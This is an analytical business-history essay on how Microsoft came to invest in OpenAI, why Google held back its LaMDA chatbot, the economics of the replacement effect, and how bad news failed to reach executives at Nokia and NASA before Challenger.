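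The labs had gone on to use the infrastructure they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Google had published BERT's design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train the large version because its computing systems weren't up to the job. That version had 340 million parameters, about a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft finished, Google had had a year to put the model into products and work on bigger ones. Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into the gaps between the two companies.

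He also saw the results in competing products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points because of models like BERT, and Gmail's suggested text was getting "scarily good". He added that Microsoft had very smart machine-learning people working on search, vision and speech, but that its core deep-learning teams were tiny and their ambitions had been constrained. To have absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge, Microsoft needed working clusters of chips as well as people who understood the paper.

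News reports are sometimes unclear about what alarmed Scott. *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (Confino, 2024) slightly misquotes Scott's admission and connects it to the board game Go. Warren says that Scott became much more impressed when OpenAI moved into language. But in the unredacted part of the email, the only language model Scott names is Google's, and he measures Microsoft's shortfall against Google. He saw OpenAI as the remedy. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, saying that it explained why he wanted to do the deal.

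That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's trial testimony, they wrote in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own program would be slow and risky. Microsoft also needed what Scott called a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what it had to build. Google had such users internally.

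Eighteen months earlier, Scott had seen no benefit to Microsoft in providing OpenAI with raw computing. Now providing it was one of his main reasons to invest. Zander had written in August 2017 that OpenAI's scale would be "a good forcing function" for Azure, but nobody gave the idea much weight, because Microsoft's leaders don't seem to have known then that Azure's systems needed a push to improve.

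Nadella testified that Gates still preferred in-house work and was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an interview in which Nadella recalled Gates saying, "you’re going to burn this billion dollars." According to Nadella's deposition, he and Scott went ahead because they had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

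The 2019 deal was also better than the one Microsoft had turned down. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm that could take investment, and Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights, a commercial license to the technology and an effective veto over major decisions. Hood calculated that if OpenAI succeeded, most of Microsoft's return would come from Azure revenue.

### Christensen on existing customers

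Zander's $500 million test resembles the mechanism in Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the best-known account of how good companies miss new technologies. Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that a firm's existing customers largely determine how it spends its money. Staff and middle managers choose which proposals to send upward, and they do best by backing products that current customers want and that earn the usual profit. Senior managers may never see other proposals, or may see them only with weak sales forecasts.

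One of his examples is Seagate, which made 5.25-inch disk drives for desktop computers. In 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, who made desktop machines and wanted more storage for less money. The small drive held less and cost more per megabyte, so marketing lowered its sales forecast and management shelved the project. New companies sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers, who cared about size and weight, and improved the drives until they suited desktops as well. Seagate began shipping its own 3.5-inch drives in early 1988.

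At Microsoft, too, the people closest to the business asked what the project would earn compared with serving other customers. But Christensen's theory fits this case only loosely. The disruptive technologies he describes usually start out cheap and inferior, and attract only customers whom the leading firm doesn't want. OpenAI's request was expensive. Nadella also saw the proposal at the very beginning, before middle managers could filter it out.

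Christensen's theory explains Microsoft's reversal better than its earlier refusal. He found that established firms respond well to technologies that improve the products their customers already buy, even when they are difficult and expensive. AI that won games had little to do with Microsoft's products, but once AI was improving Google's search and email, Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI within weeks of Scott's email.

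### The critics

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's evidence in her 2014 New Yorker essay *The Disruption Machine*. She argued that he had hand-picked his cases and stopped following them when it suited his theory. Seagate was the largest disk-drive company in 1997, the year his book came out, while many of the newcomers that had supposedly beaten it no longer existed. She also pointed out that Christensen had predicted in 2007 that the iPhone would not succeed.

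Christensen told Bloomberg Businessweek in an interview that Lepore had ignored his later books, where he had revised the theory. He admitted he had been wrong about the iPhone, which he had judged as a better phone when it was competing with laptops. This explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to make forecasts with a theory if the comparison can be changed after a forecast fails. Lepore's point about Seagate also matters for Microsoft, because Seagate was roughly three years late with a crucial product and still led its industry a decade later.

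Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh made a more systematic check in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015). They took 77 cases that Christensen and his coauthor Michael Raynor had used in two books and consulted 79 experts on the industries involved. They asked whether each case had four elements of the theory:

1. The established firms were steadily improving their products.
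2. Those improvements went beyond what customers needed.
3. The firms had the ability to respond to the new competitor but did not use it.
4. They floundered as a result.

Only seven of the 77 cases (9%) had all four. In many of the rest, the experts blamed other causes, such as old obligations, changing costs or lack of ability.

The 9% figure is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because it doesn't show that the separate mechanisms are rare. If each element were present in 55% of cases, independently of the others, all four would appear together in about 9%. Expert judgments made years later are also open to hindsight bias. But Christensen and Raynor chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so even a moderate failure rate is damaging.

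A few months later, in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Christensen, Raynor and Rory McDonald said that people applied the theory far too widely and that it was never meant to explain all business success or failure. They also stressed that disruption can take decades and that established firms sometimes survive it. Raynor had tested the theory more directly in *The Innovator's Manifesto* (2011), where business students who learned it became better at picking which Intel-funded ventures had survived. This is useful evidence about new ventures, but it comes from one of the theory's developers and doesn't test whether the theory explains why large firms turn projects down.

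Microsoft would not count as a full case under King and Baatartogtokh's test. It did not flounder, and it arguably lacked the ability to respond in 2018, since it struggled to train BERT a year later. Christensen's narrower observation is still useful: a company applying its usual financial test can reject a technology before anyone has worked out what it can do.

### Polaroid's cameras and Polaroid's film

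Polaroid is an example of a company that did have the skills. Mary Tripsas and Giovanni Gavetti studied it in *Capabilities, Cognition, and Inertia* (2000), using company records and interviews with managers and engineers. Polaroid sold its instant cameras cheaply and earned its profit on the film. It began working on electronic imaging in 1981, and by 1989 it was spending 42% of its research budget on a range of digital technologies. By 1992 it had a prototype digital camera with 1.9 million pixels, when most competitors offered about 480,000.

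Polaroid did not sell a digital camera of this kind until 1996. Senior managers believed Polaroid made money from film, so they kept asking where the film was. The digital group could promise gross margins of about 38%, compared with around 70% on film. Economists would see a replacement effect, in which a company has less incentive to launch a product that displaces its existing profits. Tripsas and Gavetti put more weight on what managers believed. Polaroid's leaders were happy to spend for years on uncertain science because they saw the company as driven by technology, but they could not accept a business that gave customers nothing to keep buying.

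Polaroid went bankrupt in 2001. It might have failed anyway, because phones later destroyed most of the market for cheap digital cameras as well. Tripsas and Gavetti studied a single company, and their interviewees knew that its digital strategy had gone badly.

Microsoft's position in 2019 was nearly the reverse of Polaroid's. It lacked some of the skills, but the investment suited its business. OpenAI would spend heavily on Azure, just as Polaroid's customers kept buying film, and Hood could see the profit in familiar terms. Nadella deserves credit for acting on Scott's email, but he did not have to overcome what stopped Polaroid, because Microsoft could accept that language models mattered without changing its idea of how it made money.

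### Was the refusal a mistake?

The best defense of Microsoft's executives is that their decision about the deal was sound, even if they misjudged AI. This defense is strong for the August 2017 request. Suppose an early claim on OpenAI's work had been worth $1 billion, the amount Microsoft invested in 2019. Losing $150 million to get it would have made sense only if the chance of success was above 15%, and winning a video game did not justify that much confidence. OpenAI was also still a nonprofit that published its research, so Microsoft could read much of it for free.

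The smaller request, for $35–50 million in credits, is harder to dismiss. If Microsoft's costs were still 42% of list prices, the credits would have cost it $15–21 million. Assuming again that success would have been worth $1 billion, a 2% chance of it would have justified that cost. Altman was also offering to share technology, although the offer was vague and probably not exclusive. Zander's test seems to support paying, and his colleagues didn't show why it should not apply. Still, the $1 billion figure dates from 2019, and reasonable people in January 2018 could have put the value much lower. OpenAI's later success does not settle whether Microsoft should have agreed. Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth some $135 billion by October 2025, but Nadella says he never expected a hundredfold return.

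Microsoft could have declined to pay for OpenAI's Dota work and still acted on what it suggested about computing, by spending a few million dollars on larger experiments of its own. But by Scott's account, Microsoft's deep-learning teams were still small and constrained in mid-2019. His admission fits this reading, since he regretted dismissing the research and did not mention the deal.

The eighteen-month delay was also fairly short and, judged by the outcome, hardly a miss. Microsoft committed its money five months after GPT-2, almost a year before GPT-3 and more than three years before ChatGPT. Few large companies moved sooner, and by waiting Microsoft got a license and a veto that nobody had offered it in 2018.

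But part of that was luck. OpenAI had moved its work to Google's cloud and was looking for money throughout 2018, and Google or Amazon could have made a large investment before Microsoft came back. In the published emails, Microsoft gave reasons for saying no but didn't set a date to reconsider or name anyone to watch for the developments that would have changed Scott's mind. The company looked again because it was embarrassed by BERT.

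The delay also left Microsoft with fewer choices. In January 2018 it still had time to build its own large program, as Gates wanted. By June 2019 its executives thought that building one without OpenAI would take too long. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

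## Google's chatbot and the risk to an existing business

Microsoft's executives had to judge another organization's research from the outside, but Google's executives could talk to a chatbot their own researchers had built. The researchers asked several times to let outsiders try it, and the executives kept refusing.

### From side project to Bard

Around 2018, Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started building a chatbot as a side project. He had wanted to make computers converse convincingly since childhood. Other Google researchers helped him refine the program, called Meena, which the company did not reveal publicly until it published a paper in January 2020. The main account of what followed, Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, relies largely on current and former employees.

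The Meena team wanted to release the chatbot, even if only in the limited way OpenAI had released GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, said Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced those principles in 2018, around the time employees were protesting an AI project for the US military. Some employees also worried about a repeat of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to write messages supporting Adolf Hitler.

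Noam Shazeer, one of the eight researchers behind the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas told colleagues that programs like it would revolutionize how people search the internet. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into the Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, which could have led to a very large launch because Assistant had more than 500 million users a month. But executives would not allow a public demo.

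In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said publicly that the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of language models and then complaining about the request. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. In May 2021 Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference, but only through two recorded conversations, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Researchers had prepared the conversations days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai.

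When De Freitas and Shazeer took steps to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, without promising to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters. Shazeer later said they had decided "we’d probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

Accounts differ on whether Google released a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, says the company considered releasing one then but dropped the idea when his claim that the program was sentient caused controversy. Pichai says Google did launch a restricted version that month, in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Both could be right if Google had originally planned a less restricted release.

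After ChatGPT came out, Google was reportedly in a "code red", and Pichai reassigned departments to work on AI, according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. On February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA.

### Brin and Pichai look back

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford University in December 2025 that the company "for sure messed up" (transcript, Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). He said Google didn't take the transformer seriously enough when it published the paper, didn't necessarily invest in scaling up the computing, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He called OpenAI's decision to pursue the idea "a super smart insight".

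Pichai gave a more favorable account in a 2026 interview on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. He said Google had used transformers in Search straight away, which produced some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. He said Google had also thought of a product like ChatGPT, and that LaMDA was an early version of it. But the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", and Google had no complete version trained with human feedback, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. He added that Google, as a search company, may have had a higher bar for quality.

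Pichai also thinks OpenAI had a clearer view of AI progress than Google because it could see its models being used for programming through GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing code. He suspects that the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 was more obvious in programming than in ordinary language. If so, Google's impressive chatbot may have been a poor guide to how fast the technology was improving.

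The two men disagree less than they seem to, because Google could put small transformers into Search quickly and still fail to find out what much larger ones could do. Brin's statement deserves some extra weight because he was criticizing his own company, but it may be too harsh on Google in 2017, when there was little sign that transformers would lead to a chatbot. His criticism applies better from 2020, after Meena and GPT-3. Pichai was in charge when Google turned the researchers down, so he has more reason than Brin to make the decisions sound sensible.

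### The economics of replacing a good product

The replacement effect, one explanation for Polaroid's slowness with digital cameras, goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Suppose a company earns 100 from its existing product and would earn 120 if it launched a new one. Of that 120, 100 replaces money it was already making, so it gains only 20. A newcomer that took over the market with the same product would gain 120. If developing and launching the product costs 40, the newcomer goes ahead and the incumbent doesn't, even though both understand the technology equally well.

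Richard Gilbert and David Newbery answered this argument in 1982. If the incumbent can keep its 100 by doing nothing, it gains only 20 by moving first. But if a rival would otherwise enter and leave each firm with 50, moving first earns the incumbent 120 instead of 50, a gain of 70, while the rival gains only 50 by entering. The incumbent then has the stronger incentive, because two competing firms earn less in total than one firm would alone.

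The answer therefore depends on how likely the incumbent thinks the rival is. If it puts the probability at *p*, it expects to earn 50*p* + 100(1 − *p*) by waiting. Launching brings in 120, so the gain is

120 − [50*p* + 100(1 − *p*)] = 20 + 50*p*

With a launch cost of 40, the incumbent should launch if it thinks the chance of a rival, *p*, is above 40%. Its incentive is stronger than the rival's when *p* is above 60%.

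There is a catch, which matters a great deal for chatbots. Gilbert and Newbery's argument assumes that moving first keeps the rival out, as a patent might. Google had published the transformer design, and launching LaMDA would not have stopped OpenAI from launching ChatGPT. The incumbent might also be able to wait, watch the rival and catch up. The last two rows of this table use further invented figures to show how much these possibilities change the result:

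| Situation | Earns by waiting | Earns by launching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival is coming | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| A rival is coming, and launching keeps it out | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| The same, but the incumbent could catch up later | 90 | 120 | 30 |
| A rival is coming whatever the incumbent does | 50 | 60 | 10 |

In the last row, the incumbent is certain that a rival is coming, yet it has even less reason to launch than if it expected none. An executive who believed this could have correctly predicted how well ChatGPT would do and still held LaMDA back.

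*Disruptive Timing* presents a model in which a rival can also delay or prevent an incumbent's response by choosing when to enter the market. OpenAI doesn't seem to have timed ChatGPT's launch to do this. Elad Gil, who interviewed Pichai with Collison, remembered it as "a little bit of a buried launch", and Collison said ChatGPT's success was clearly a surprise.

### Evidence from hard disks

*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measured the replacement effect in the hard-disk industry, which Christensen used for his theory of disruption. It studied the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which caught Seagate unprepared, and found that incumbents' wish to avoid competing with their own products could explain at least 57% of the gap between incumbents and entrants in adopting the new drives.

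Over four changes of disk size, only about half of the incumbents moved to the next generation, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. In an early version of the study, Igami (2011) estimated that an incumbent was about half as likely as an entrant to make the move in any given year, after allowing for differences such as the firm's home region and type of business. But incumbents might have been slow for other reasons, such as being worse at developing new drives or expecting too many competitors.

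To separate the causes, Igami built a model of the industry from 1981 to 1998 in three steps:

1. Sales and prices showed how readily buyers replaced one kind of drive with the other, and so how much of its old business a firm would lose.
2. The same data gave estimates of production costs and of the profit each firm would make with any given number of competitors.
3. Igami then looked for the adoption costs that best explained when firms had actually entered, left or switched, assuming that they looked ahead and took one another's plans into account.

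Igami used the model to simulate an industry in which incumbents ignored the damage to their own sales, to see how much of the gap in adoption between incumbents and entrants disappeared. In Igami (2013), a working paper, the share of incumbents that had adopted was 10.32 percentage points below the share of entrants, averaged over the years. The paper estimated that at least 51% of this gap disappeared in the simulation.

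In the working paper's estimates, adopting the new drives cost incumbents 1.99 in the model's units and entrants 4.60, which seems to contradict the usual view that established firms are worse at innovating. But the entrants' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and a firm that left could sell up for 4.00. Igami suggests that only the remaining 0.60 may be the cost of innovation itself, in which case entrants were better at innovating. The working paper also has no usable standard errors for these estimates, so their precision is unclear.

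Gilbert and Newbery's effect appears in the model too. Incumbents became more eager to adopt small drives as the market for them was about to take off. The yearly chance that an incumbent would adopt peaked at 37% in 1988, then fell to about 1%, because about a dozen firms were already making the new drives and joining them was no longer worth the cost. An incumbent that waited too long could therefore have a good reason never to adopt.

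Like Google, the disk makers in Igami's study could see the new product and still delayed. They broadly agreed on which sizes would come next, and Google's leaders had seen LaMDA. But the 57% figure can't be applied to Google, because the disk industry had many competitors and well-understood products, while Google dominated its market and couldn't know how people would use a chatbot.

### Was Google protecting search?

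Google had a large business to protect. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people fewer reasons to look at a page of links and ads. It also sends fewer visitors to the websites whose text it draws on, and Google already had long-running disputes with news publishers.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who worked at Google at the time, gives the most direct testimony. He says about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" and the other half thought LaMDA was the future of search. He recalls the skeptics saying that LaMDA would never be safe, that it would always make things up, and that "It’s going to undermine our search business." ITPro quotes him from a podcast recorded after he had begun running Microsoft's AI business, so he was talking about a competitor. He doesn't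 say which of those worries persuaded the executives.

The refusals are weaker evidence for this explanation. Google also refused to give a few hundred outside researchers access to LaMDA, even though their access would have taken almost nothing from search advertising. People mostly used Assistant for tasks such as checking the weather and scheduling appointments, so a test there was a smaller threat than a chatbot on Google's home page. From early 2022, Google was also internally demonstrating search products with AI-written answers, which would be odd if it wanted to keep such answers out of search. No published document from the time shows an executive rejecting LaMDA because of advertising, but that proves little, because executives would have had good reason not to write it down.

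### Was Google worried about its reputation?

This explanation has the best support for the period before ChatGPT. Nemade, Pichai, Brin and Google's spokesman all give some version of it, and the 2018 principles were public before anyone asked to release Meena. The problems were also real, as tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that don't exist. In a talk published by Stanford GSB (2022) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Pichai said that companies "become more conservative in decision making as you grow".

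If safety had been the only concern, however, Google should have been more willing to approve small, controlled trials, since these are how a company finds out what goes wrong. Thorough training with human feedback was also an obvious way to make LaMDA safer, but by Pichai's account nobody had completed it. The company says it did improve LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but it seems to have treated the chatbot's faults more as grounds for refusal than as problems to fix by a deadline.

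Google's standard for releasing a chatbot also changed after ChatGPT. Google said it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement. Reputation can explain that change, because once people had forgiven ChatGPT's mistakes, Google had less to fear from its own. The economics above can also explain it, because Google now had an actual rival. The speed of Bard's release is consistent with both explanations.

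Worries about Google's reputation and about its search business overlap. People use Google Search because they trust it, so an embarrassing chatbot could reduce Google's advertising revenue even if nobody used the chatbot instead of Search. Testing the chatbot under another name would have helped to separate the two worries, because it would have protected Google's reputation without removing the threat to search. Executives who cared only about reputation should have welcomed such a test.

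### Did Google spend too little on computing?

Underinvestment can't explain why Google didn't give the public access to a chatbot it already had, but it helps explain why Google had nothing better ready in late 2022. Pichai admits that Google was behind on the most advanced language models at the time.

In a 2018 talk, Shazeer had argued for a large investment. He reproduced the talk in his slides for a 2025 computer-chip conference (Shazeer (2025), in *Hot Chips Keynote*). In it, he compared two models trained on Wikipedia, each asked to write an article about Abraham Lincoln without having seen the real one. The model with 33 million parameters called Lincoln "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The one with 5 billion parameters, more than three times the size of GPT-2, wrote a believable biography but wrongly said that he was the 19th president (he was the 16th) and was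 born in Newark. Anyone at the talk could have seen the rapid progress and the kind of error that worried Google's executives.

He then worked out how much computing power a much bigger model would need. Training a model with a billion parameters on a billion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one rented Google AI processor could do in roughly a day. Increasing both to 100 billion takes 10,000 times as many operations. Finishing that training in a week would require 10¹⁷ operations per second, and his next slide read "So build a supercomputer".

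His slide gave the rental price as $1.35 an hour. At that price, 10,000 processor-days would cost about $324,000, and GPT-3's training, which took about five times as many operations, would cost roughly $1.7 million. The actual cost would have been several times higher, because thousands of processors lose time passing data to one another, and a team also pays for salaries and failed attempts. But even $20 million would have been a small expense for Google, which designed its own AI chips and had run huge data centers for years. As Brin told the Stanford audience, the company already had the research and much of the equipment.

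The slides don't name the 2018 audience, so it isn't clear from them whether anyone with a budget rejected Shazeer's plan. The team also got more computing power when Meena became LaMDA. Still, Brin's statement fits Shazeer's arithmetic well. Part of the reason may have been technical, since DeepMind's leaders doubted that language models were a promising direction. Pichai said on Cheeky Pint that annual capital spending has since grown from about $30 billion to about $180 billion, which is his answer to people who say Google doesn't take AI's future seriously.

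### The defense of waiting

Events in early 2023 partly supported Google's caution. The first previews of Google's and Microsoft's chatbots both contained factual errors, and Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after users reported disturbing replies. A Google spokesman correctly said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for people to use every day.

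The other part of the defense is that Google recovered. Collison recalled that in spring and summer 2025, many investors thought its search business was finished. By the time Google made a deal with Apple, Peers could write in *Why Google Should Take Note of Meta’s Savvy Hire* that Google "might be running away with the AI market". Pichai compares ChatGPT to YouTube and Instagram, which surprised Google and Facebook before the two companies bought them. The comparison is somewhat generous to Google, because Microsoft's deals with OpenAI had made it unlikely that Google could buy OpenAI.

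But the recovery was incomplete, and it cost Google money. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, roughly 1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue, to license Character's technology in a deal that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. Shazeer left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that Google's best models at the time often ranked outside the top five, and that current and former employees still described its culture as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. Kahn also thinks Google may have relaxed once ChatGPT no longer seemed to threaten search. Rankings change within months, so neither Google's best nor its worst ranking is strong evidence of how well it recovered.

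Google's recovery suggests that its refusal to release LaMDA may have been reasonable, even though OpenAI launched a chatbot first. Google has billions of users, its own chips and a great deal of money, so it could expect to catch up if a rival moved first. In the table above, being able to catch up cuts the gain from launching from 70 to 30. Waiting was therefore less dangerous for Google than for a company without those advantages.

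### Preparing without releasing

None of this excuses Google for being behind. A company can decide not to release a system and still act on what it has learned from it. Google could have trained a much larger model, paid people to rate LaMDA's answers, and planned what to do with Search when somebody else launched a good chatbot. It could have done all of this privately, without risking its reputation or losing advertising.

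The replacement effect also doesn't justify Google's failure to prepare, because it concerns products on sale. Preparation costs money but doesn't take customers away from existing products. In the numerical example, suppose Google could have spent 5 on preparation and so kept 90 instead of 50 if a rival appeared. That spending is worthwhile if the chance of a rival is above one in eight. By late 2021 the chance was surely higher, since OpenAI had listed dialogue agents among the uses of its models in 2019 and two Google researchers had just left to start a chatbot company.

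Google had done some of this work before ChatGPT existed, through AI Test Kitchen and the search demonstrations, and Bard could hardly have appeared within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release otherwise. At the end of 2022, Google lacked a leading language model and a finished version of its chatbot trained with human feedback. It could have developed both without a public launch.

Google also lacked a clear condition for changing its mind. It says it often reassesses when to release products, but nobody has published a target that LaMDA had to meet. When Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, he could have offered them one. For example, Google could have agreed to open the chatbot to a few thousand users once its rate of toxic or false answers fell below a set level. That would have committed Google to very little and given the two researchers a clear goal.

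## Why doubts and bad news do not reach decision-makers

In some organizations, people who know about a problem keep quiet, or describe it so gently that their superiors draw the wrong conclusion. Many of Nokia's middle managers knew how badly its software development was going, but its executives did not, even though they had known about the iPhone a year before its launch. At Google, by contrast, De Freitas and Shazeer told executives what they thought of their chatbot, and Pichai saw a demonstration.

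### Nokia from 2005 to 2010

In 2007 Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, sold 49% of the world's smartphones. By 2010 its share was 34%, while Apple's had risen from 3% to 16%. Vuori and Huy (2016) tried to explain the decline in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process*, using 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts.

Nokia's leaders were well informed about Apple. Staff had fairly good specifications of the iPhone about a year ahead, and one of them warned in a market review that Nokia had no touch screens in development. The chief executive forwarded the warning, writing "Please take action on this", and another manager remembered him raising touch screens at every executive meeting. But he and his colleagues lacked an accurate picture of Symbian, Nokia's main smartphone operating system. Its design was antiquated, and developers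 needed far longer to adapt it than their superiors believed.

Vuori and Huy describe a cycle that kept the executives misinformed:

1. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders. One said it "made my hair stand on end" to learn that the iPhone would run on software Apple had developed for its computers. They also expected to lose their jobs if they missed quarterly targets.
2. They pressed middle managers to deliver touch-screen phones quickly, without telling them how serious the threat was. In public they played down Apple and Google, partly because admitting Symbian's weakness would have hurt sales.
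3. Middle managers feared their superiors and colleagues much more than they feared Apple. Nokia's chairman, its chief executive until 2006, was notorious for shouting at people. Reorganizations forced staff to reapply for their jobs, and few employers in Finland could offer anything comparable. Sales were still excellent, so the competition did not seem urgent.
4. Middle managers promised what their superiors wanted and left out the bad news. One recalled a supervisor ordering changes to the data points on a chart to make progress look better. Another unit expected to be late but kept quiet, hoping that a different unit would admit a delay first.
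5. Top managers had no software engineers among them, so they couldn't check these reports. They concluded that Nokia could deliver what they had asked for.
6. They kept up the pressure. Developers took more shortcuts, the software got worse, and middle managers had more to hide.

The false schedules also ruled out repairs that would have helped. One top manager recalled that phones came out one or two years late, but that people in meetings always said they were a month or two away. Suppose a phone is really 18 months away, and spending six months on the operating system first would cut those 18 months in half. The phone would then be ready in 15 months, so the work is worth doing. An executive who thinks the phone is two months away would expect the same work to make it seven months away, and would refuse.

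Executives could have discounted the good news only if they had known how often managers hid trouble. Suppose half of a company's projects are in serious trouble. The managers of all the healthy projects report that they are on schedule, and so do the managers of 80% of the troubled ones. Then 44% of the projects with good reports are in trouble. An executive who thinks that only 10% of troubled projects are reported as on schedule would estimate 9%.

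Some of the optimism would have arisen without fear. A software manager who told his superiors that their plans were unrealistic lost responsibilities because "someone else always said yes". Suppose five honest managers estimate a job that will take 12 months, and each is equally likely to guess 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 months. If the executive always gives the job to the manager with the shortest estimate, the winning estimate will average just under nine months.

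A few middle managers were less afraid, usually because they already had money and achievements. One, who had worked at Nokia for more than 15 years and earned millions of euros, confronted top managers directly, and they sidelined him. Making it safer to speak would not have been enough at Nokia unless the executives had also become more willing to believe pessimists.

### The trouble with interviews after a failure

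Vuori and Huy did their interviews between November 2012 and February 2014, when everyone knew Nokia had lost. A middle manager who had a vague worry in 2008 could sincerely remember it as knowledge. Blaming fear also suits both groups, since top managers can say their subordinates misled them and middle managers can say they were too frightened to speak. But several people admitted things that made them look bad. One top manager said the whole top team had no real software competence, and middle managers confessed to hiding delays.

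As a precaution, the researchers asked people at different levels about the same events separately, and asked for particular incidents rather than general impressions. They also found evidence from before the outcome was clear, including private notes from 2005 to 2007 that mention fear and a 2007 news article about fear driving Nokia's staff to join unions. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the fear as hindsight, but it is weaker evidence that fear, rather than ordinary optimism, distorted the schedules.

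Vuori and Huy showed their model to 23 of the people they had interviewed, and 21 agreed with it. That is weaker support than it sounds, because people easily accept a finished explanation of a painful event. They also sent a summary to 331 former managers and asked especially for disagreement. Only 37 replied, of whom 34 confirmed the main findings.

The larger problem is that the study covers only one company. Vuori and Huy note that people at Apple were afraid of Steve Jobs too, but he understood the technology well enough that they could not mislead him about it. If so, fear does the most damage when the people in charge can't check what they hear. The comparison appears only in a footnote, based on published accounts of Apple, and nobody has tested the idea across many firms. Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause of Nokia's decline, and Nokia would have had to replace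 Symbian even if its managers had been perfectly honest.

### Challenger and the habit of accepting damage

In the best-known case of an ignored warning, the engineers did speak up. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts a conference call on the evening of January 27, 1986, in which 34 people in three locations discussed whether the space shuttle Challenger could launch the next morning. Forecasters expected 22°F overnight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, worried that cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the boosters. They advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. Challenger took off at 36°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

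The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, and the press concluded that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly overridden the engineers (Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*). The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same view. She was looking for an organization that had broken its own rules, and NASA seemed to be one. She changed her mind after reading the commission's source documents in the National Archives, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it. The commission had misunderstood the managers' technical language, and therefore how they made their decisions.

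*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, places the important events in the five years before the launch. Engineers could not observe the O-rings in flight, so they predicted how the seals would behave and inspected them afterwards. When they found damage, they worked out a cause and fixed it, for example by using heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the remaining damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, but together they moved NASA a long way from its original standard.

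A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had a 5% chance of disaster, there would still be about a 29% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA could also learn little from those flights about a launch at 36°F.

Vaughan's second explanation is structural secrecy, her term for how the division of work hides information even when nobody intends to. Knowledge about the shuttle was scattered among separate groups, and secrecy within those groups made this worse, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005). A manager who approved a launch saw the conclusion of a long technical argument but not the doubts and compromises behind it. Vaughan thought the engineers' habits alone could not explain why the pattern lasted. She also attributed it to this secrecy and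 to the production pressure that everyone had come to regard as a normal part of the job.

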